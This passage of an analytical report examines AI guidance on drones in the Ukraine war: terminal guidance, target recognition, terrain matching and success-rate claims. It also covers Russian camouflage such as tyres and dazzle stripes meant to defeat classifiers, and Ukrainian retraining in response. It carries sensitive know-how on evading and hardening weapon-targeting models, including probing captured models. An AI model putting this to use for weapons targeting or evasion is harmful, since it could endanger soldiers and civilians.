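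Terminal guidance, the automatic steering of a weapon over the last stretch before impact, deals with both problems. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and a small onboard computer then steers the drone to it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross a 300-metre jamming zone, and it can fly that stretch without the pilot. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module, a camera and a small circuit board with software, cost about $50 to $100.

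Developers also found a way to resist jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries video and commands, so radio noise cannot interrupt them. Russia used these drones to great effect from mid-2024, and Ukraine then raced to catch up, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thinks Russia developed the drones partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

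### Target lock, target recognition and terrain matching

The software on these drones may do any of three jobs, and an opponent has to defeat each in a different way. News reports often call all of the drones "AI drones", whichever job the software does.

Target lock follows an object that someone has already chosen. The software stores the object's appearance in one video frame, finds the closest match in the next, and steers the drone towards it. It does not need to identify what the object is. It fails if it loses the object or drifts onto something nearby. In a video published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Nothing suggests that the vehicle's crew caused this.

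Target recognition finds and identifies objects using a classifier trained on pictures of military equipment. It can point out a truck to the pilot or select it as a target without human approval. Camouflage and decoys mainly threaten this function, because they change the images the classifier has to process.

Terrain-matching software works out where the drone is by comparing the roads, rivers and fields below with stored satellite pictures, so the drone can do without satellite navigation, which is easy to jam. A simpler method, visual odometry, measures how the ground shifts from one frame to the next, but its errors add up. An error of 1 per cent over 100 kilometres would put the drone a kilometre off course, and matching the view against a stored map would correct this. Odometry is harder at greater heights because fewer details are visible. The American manufacturer Skydio could at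 first use its version only below 30 metres, and later extended it to 300.

Some drones combine all three. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of its "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a chosen map square. The onboard computer then works out the drone's position from the terrain, looks for military equipment, marks a target and guides the dive.

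Jamming can still stop an attack before the drone locks onto its target, because a pilot who loses the video before the target comes into view cannot start the lock. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line, not just near likely targets, so pilots had trouble from the moment of launch. One widely used system, VGI-9, partly solves this with a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. Jamming after the lock can also prevent the pilot from correcting the aim or calling off the attack. The claim in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that "jamming is impossible" with these drones is therefore true at most of the last few hundred metres.

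### How much the software helps

Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. The study's summary says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, and that a unit can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, the average number needed is 1/p, which is about 8 when p is 12 per cent and 1.3 when p is 75 per cent.

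The summary describes the improvement as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. For a skilled pilot who already hits the target 30 to 50 per cent of the time, the improvement would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times. The software therefore helps novices most, which suits an army short of trained people. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

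These estimates come from interviews with people who fly, buy or sell drones, not from a controlled trial. They could also change a great deal depending on which flights are counted. Suppose the guidance hits 90 per cent of the targets it locks onto, but half of the drones lose their link before the pilot finds a target. The success rate is then 90 per cent for drones that lock on, but 45 per cent for all drones launched.

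The reported range of target recognition varies just as widely. CSIS says the range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets.

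Different cameras could explain much of this gap. At 1 kilometre, a cheap camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide covers 2 kilometres of ground from side to side, so a truck 7 metres long takes up about two pixels, too few for any classifier. At 300 metres the truck takes up seven or eight. A camera with a 30-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show the same truck about 25 pixels long at 1 kilometre. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels in size.

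NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) includes a demonstration by the company The Fourth Law, whose drone takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres. The drone followed a moving car after the pilot let go of the controls. The company chose the field, the car and the day, and nobody was jamming the drone or disguising the car.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
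| Most FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, or 30–50% with a skilled pilot | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Autonomous navigation raises success to 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews with officials, operators and makers |
| Recognition at 1 km on average, 2 km at best | CSIS, from the same interviews |
| Automatic detection and lock at 1 km | ZIR System, a maker, to CSIS |
| No recognition at 500 m with FPV cameras | A Ukrainian maker, cited by the Institute for the Study of War |
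| Russian vehicles identified with over 80% certainty | Lancelot Systems, a German maker, to Euromaidan Press |

The last figure is probably a confidence score, because when Lancelot's founder demonstrated the model on pictures of Russian vehicles, a percentage appeared above each one. Such a score can be high even when most of the answers are wrong, as happened with the US Air Force's experimental targeting model.

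An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected this to improve with time. He had no product to sell, so he had less reason than a maker to exaggerate, but he gave no miss rate.

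### From trials to wide use

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Most of the drones in use with machine vision still needed a person to choose their targets.

A year later, AI targeting was more widely used. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that short-range FPV drones were the first to get it on a large scale, starting in 2025, and that fixed-wing middle-strike drones followed in 2026. From spring 2026, the middle-strike drones repeatedly hit Russian supply convoys far behind the front. In October, The Fourth Law said that dozens of Ukrainian units were using its drone. Axe's account is compatible with the institute's if most of the growth in 2025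 came in the second half of the year.

Terminal guidance is widely used, but it falls short of full autonomy, in which a single weapon would navigate, search, choose a target and attack with no person involved. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that no such weapon existed yet. One drone developer in the National Guard said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

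Official statements leave it unclear how much say people still have in drone strikes. In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mother drone" that could carry two smaller drones up to 300 kilometres and autonomously find and strike targets. In June 2026 a spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that a human always authorised a strike. Both statements could be true if Ukraine requires a person to approve attacks that the machine could make alone, but outsiders cannot check whether units follow such a rule.

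Ground robots are at an earlier stage. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* reported that Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade had tested an AI navigation system on a ground robot during a combat mission. The headline called it the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground vehicle, but the system was for navigation, not choosing targets.

### Russian drones that choose a target

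Russia appears to have gone further in automating the choice of targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six, detected and selected targets, and could strike without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests.

A clearer case came between May and July 2026, when Russia tested Molniya attack drones over the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian specialists examined the drones' guidance computers. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), drawing partly on The New York Times, says that operators chose an area or general target and the drone then picked the specific object to hit. On 6 July one of the drones attacked a petrol station, probably aiming at its propane tanks, and killed three people. Experts told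 the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The drone seems to have worked as its developers intended, and nobody had fooled it. Its software contained terrain pictures and a model trained to recognise several kinds of object, including petrol station equipment.

The specialists could learn this because Russia had not encrypted the module. A captured drone with readable software gives the enemy much of what a white-box attacker needs. Engineers can run the model on pictures of their own vehicles and buildings, see which ones it recognises, and test disguises on the pictures before painting anything. Ukrainian makers encrypt their software to prevent this, and VGI-9 also requires a PIN before each mission. There is no public evidence that Ukraine has used the Molniya module to design camouflage.

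Other Russian weapons also use cameras. Specialists found the same type of NVIDIA computer in the V2U strike drone and, in June 2025, in a version of the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, could now navigate by stored images of the ground and depended less on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams.

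A landscape is much harder to disguise than a truck, because a defender could change the look of one factory but not of every road and river on the way there. Snow or darkness may disrupt terrain matching more than any planned deception. There is no well-documented case of Ukraine defeating these drones by fooling their cameras. Ukraine's other defences include interceptor drones, some of which use target lock themselves, and Zvook, a network of microphones whose software recognises drones and missiles by their sound.

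### Tyres, painted aircraft and decoys

Russia had begun disguising equipment from machine vision well before the striped trucks. In about August 2023, old car tyres appeared on the wings and bodies of bombers at Russian airbases. Some Ukrainian missiles and drones find their target by comparing their camera's view with a stored image, and a row of tyres breaks up the outline of a wing.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the example that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) treats this remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. The remark is good evidence that the idea is sound, but Moore was talking about models in general and did not say that tyres had caused a Ukrainian weapon to miss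 a bomber.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with small drones in an operation called Spiderweb. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that AI software took over when the drones lost their signal. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft after the operation. Russia evidently thought the disguise worth the trouble, but tyres are so cheap that their use is weak evidence of how well it works.

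Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, hoping to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A flat painting might fool a camera looking straight down, but it has no height and casts no shadow, so it should be less convincing from the side or to a heat sensor. Both armies also use three-dimensional decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery.

Sources disagree about whether AI makes decoys less effective. CSIS says both that decoys and camouflage confuse recognition software as well as people, and that AI can identify decoys that would fool people. The Ukrainian defence ministry says its system compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from fakes. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, reports that a Ukrainian system can already tell trucks, decoys and tanks apart. Neither the ministry nor WhoWhatWhy gives an error rate. Checking heat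 as well as shape is a sensible form of sensor fusion, but the system might still classify a heated dummy as real or a tank with a cold engine as fake.

### Black and white stripes

The first striped trucks appeared in late May 2026, as Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian supply routes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a 30 May report of one. Pictures soon showed Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with white paint over most of their surfaces, including the wheels. Some had fairly straight zebra stripes, and others had a swirling, leaf-like pattern.

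Observers called the stripes on the Russian truck dazzle camouflage, after the bold shapes that the artist Norman Wilkinson designed for British warships in 1917. Dazzle left a ship visible but made its speed and heading harder for a submarine's crew to judge, so their torpedoes were more likely to miss. The Russian stripes are probably meant instead to stop software from recognising the truck as a truck.

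Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". If nearly all of the military trucks in a classifier's training pictures were dark green, it may depend heavily on dark green surfaces with a few long, clean edges. Painting stripes on a truck deliberately creates a distribution shift by replacing the green and adding dozens of false edges. The truck still has a cab and six wheels, but the classifier may not have learned to rely on them.

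Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that weapons developers want their models to stay narrow. A model trained on military buses, for example, should not identify school buses as military. Civilian and military vehicles share many of the roads that Ukraine attacks, so a model that accepted anything shaped like a truck would put civilians at greater risk. A narrow model is safer for them but easier to evade with paint.

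The operator could lower the confidence threshold instead. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and a plain military truck typically scores 0.85 while a striped one scores 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch the striped trucks. But if this raised the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 1 to 5 per cent, a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles would produce 50 false alarms instead of 10.

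Retraining the model is the better remedy. Humphreys expects that the developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles. With enough of these images labelled "military truck", the model can learn to associate stripes with the label or to rely on features that paint does not change. Russia can then change the pattern, and the developers would have to retrain again, so any one paint scheme would work only for a short time.

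RFE/RL suggests that this may already have happened, because the swirling pattern seemed to come after the zebra stripes, but the dates make that unlikely. Newdick described both patterns on 1 June, two days after the 30 May report. That is hardly enough time for Ukraine to collect pictures, retrain its models and put them on drones, and for Russia to notice and respond. Different units may simply have painted their trucks differently.

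### Reasons to doubt the stripes

People can see a striped truck much more easily than a green one, so Newdick thinks the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, notes that people still fly the drones remotely. If a pilot sees the truck and locks onto it, the drone no longer has to recognise it. High-contrast stripes may even make the truck easier to follow from frame to frame.

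The paint could still help when one person supervises several drones. Russian bloggers think it is meant to counter the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs $6,000. The operator picks an object, which the software may have flagged, and can then leave the drone to attack. In an invented example, the software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks but only 40 per cent of striped ones. An operator watching one screen spots half of the trucks that the software misses, while an operator watching five spots a tenth. With one screen, 5 per cent of plain trucks and 30 per cent of striped trucks go unnoticed, and with five screens the shares rise to 9 and 54 per cent. In this example, the stripes become more useful as Ukraine relies more on its software.

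In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, the researcher Branka Marijan says that the stripes would also offer very little protection against a drone that mainly uses thermal imaging, because the engine stays warm under any pattern. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the result would depend on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. But good thermal cameras are expensive, so a maker of disposable drones has reason to leave them out.

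Developers could also train a model to detect the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a striped vehicle would almost certainly be Russian, and the paint would make it easier to identify than if it had been left plain. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian van or something printed on a building. Russia could exploit such a model by painting stripes on wrecks, or civilians who had heard that stripes confuse drones could paint them on their own vehicles. There is no evidence of either so far.

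No public measurement shows how well the paint works. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states the effect as a fact in its title, but the text gives Humphreys's reasoning without reporting a test. One of the Russian bloggers who published the pictures doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms and said only combat would show whether they did. Brave1 would not discuss specifics.

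Laboratory work on adversarial patches is of limited help in judging whether the stripes on Russian trucks work. Nobody appears to have computed the stripes to fool a particular model, and broad bands across a whole truck remain visible from heights at which the fine detail of a printed patch disappears. A fair test would compare how often the same type of drone hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Ukraine may have these figures, but publishing them would help Russia decide whether to keep painting its trucks.

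### Retraining during a war

Ukraine has an unusual amount of data for training machine learning models. Thousands of drones record terabytes of video every day, and a military data system called Delta gathers information from drones, satellites and ground sensors. The Fourth Law trains its recognition model on hours of combat footage. The defence ministry lets approved companies train models on selected military data inside a protected system. However, much of the footage is poor quality, and finding and labelling the useful parts is slow and expensive.

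Many Ukrainian developers keep their models small. A small model trained on a small, specialised dataset runs on a cheap chip and takes less time to retrain, so CSIS presents this approach as a way to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. However, a model trained on fewer kinds of scene may be more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

Zvook has given one of the few public figures for the speed of retraining. When Russia introduces a new drone or missile, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of its sound, and then updates all the sensors remotely. Camera models may take longer. A microphone picks up every drone that flies past, but Ukraine has to find striped trucks before it can photograph them, and the recognition model may be failing to find them. Pilots who still watch the video can also help by marking the trucks that the software missed.

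Russia has to repaint each truck separately, while Ukraine can retrain a model once and copy it to any number of drones. If repainting took four hours per truck, 2,000 trucks would take 8,000 hours of work, and Russia would have to repeat that work for every new pattern. But someone has to install the updated model on drones already in storage or at the front, and until then every repainted truck benefits. Russia can also reduce the work by painting only the trucks that carry the most valuable loads.

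Developers could try to prepare for new patterns by digitally painting thousands of random designs onto their existing truck pictures. The model would then learn to rely less on surface colour and more on shape. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and recalls Moore's worry that programmers could spend a great deal of time on each one for very little gain.

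*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explores a related approach for military vehicles. Its test pictures include vehicles under branches, netting and camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor, but it does not test stripes. The vehicles mostly remain visible in these close-up pictures, but similar types are hard to tell apart because the camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. If stripes have the same effect, a drone may still detect a vehicle on the road but be unable to tell whether it is military. The operator would then have to decide by looking at the picture, which requires a video link that Russia can still jam.
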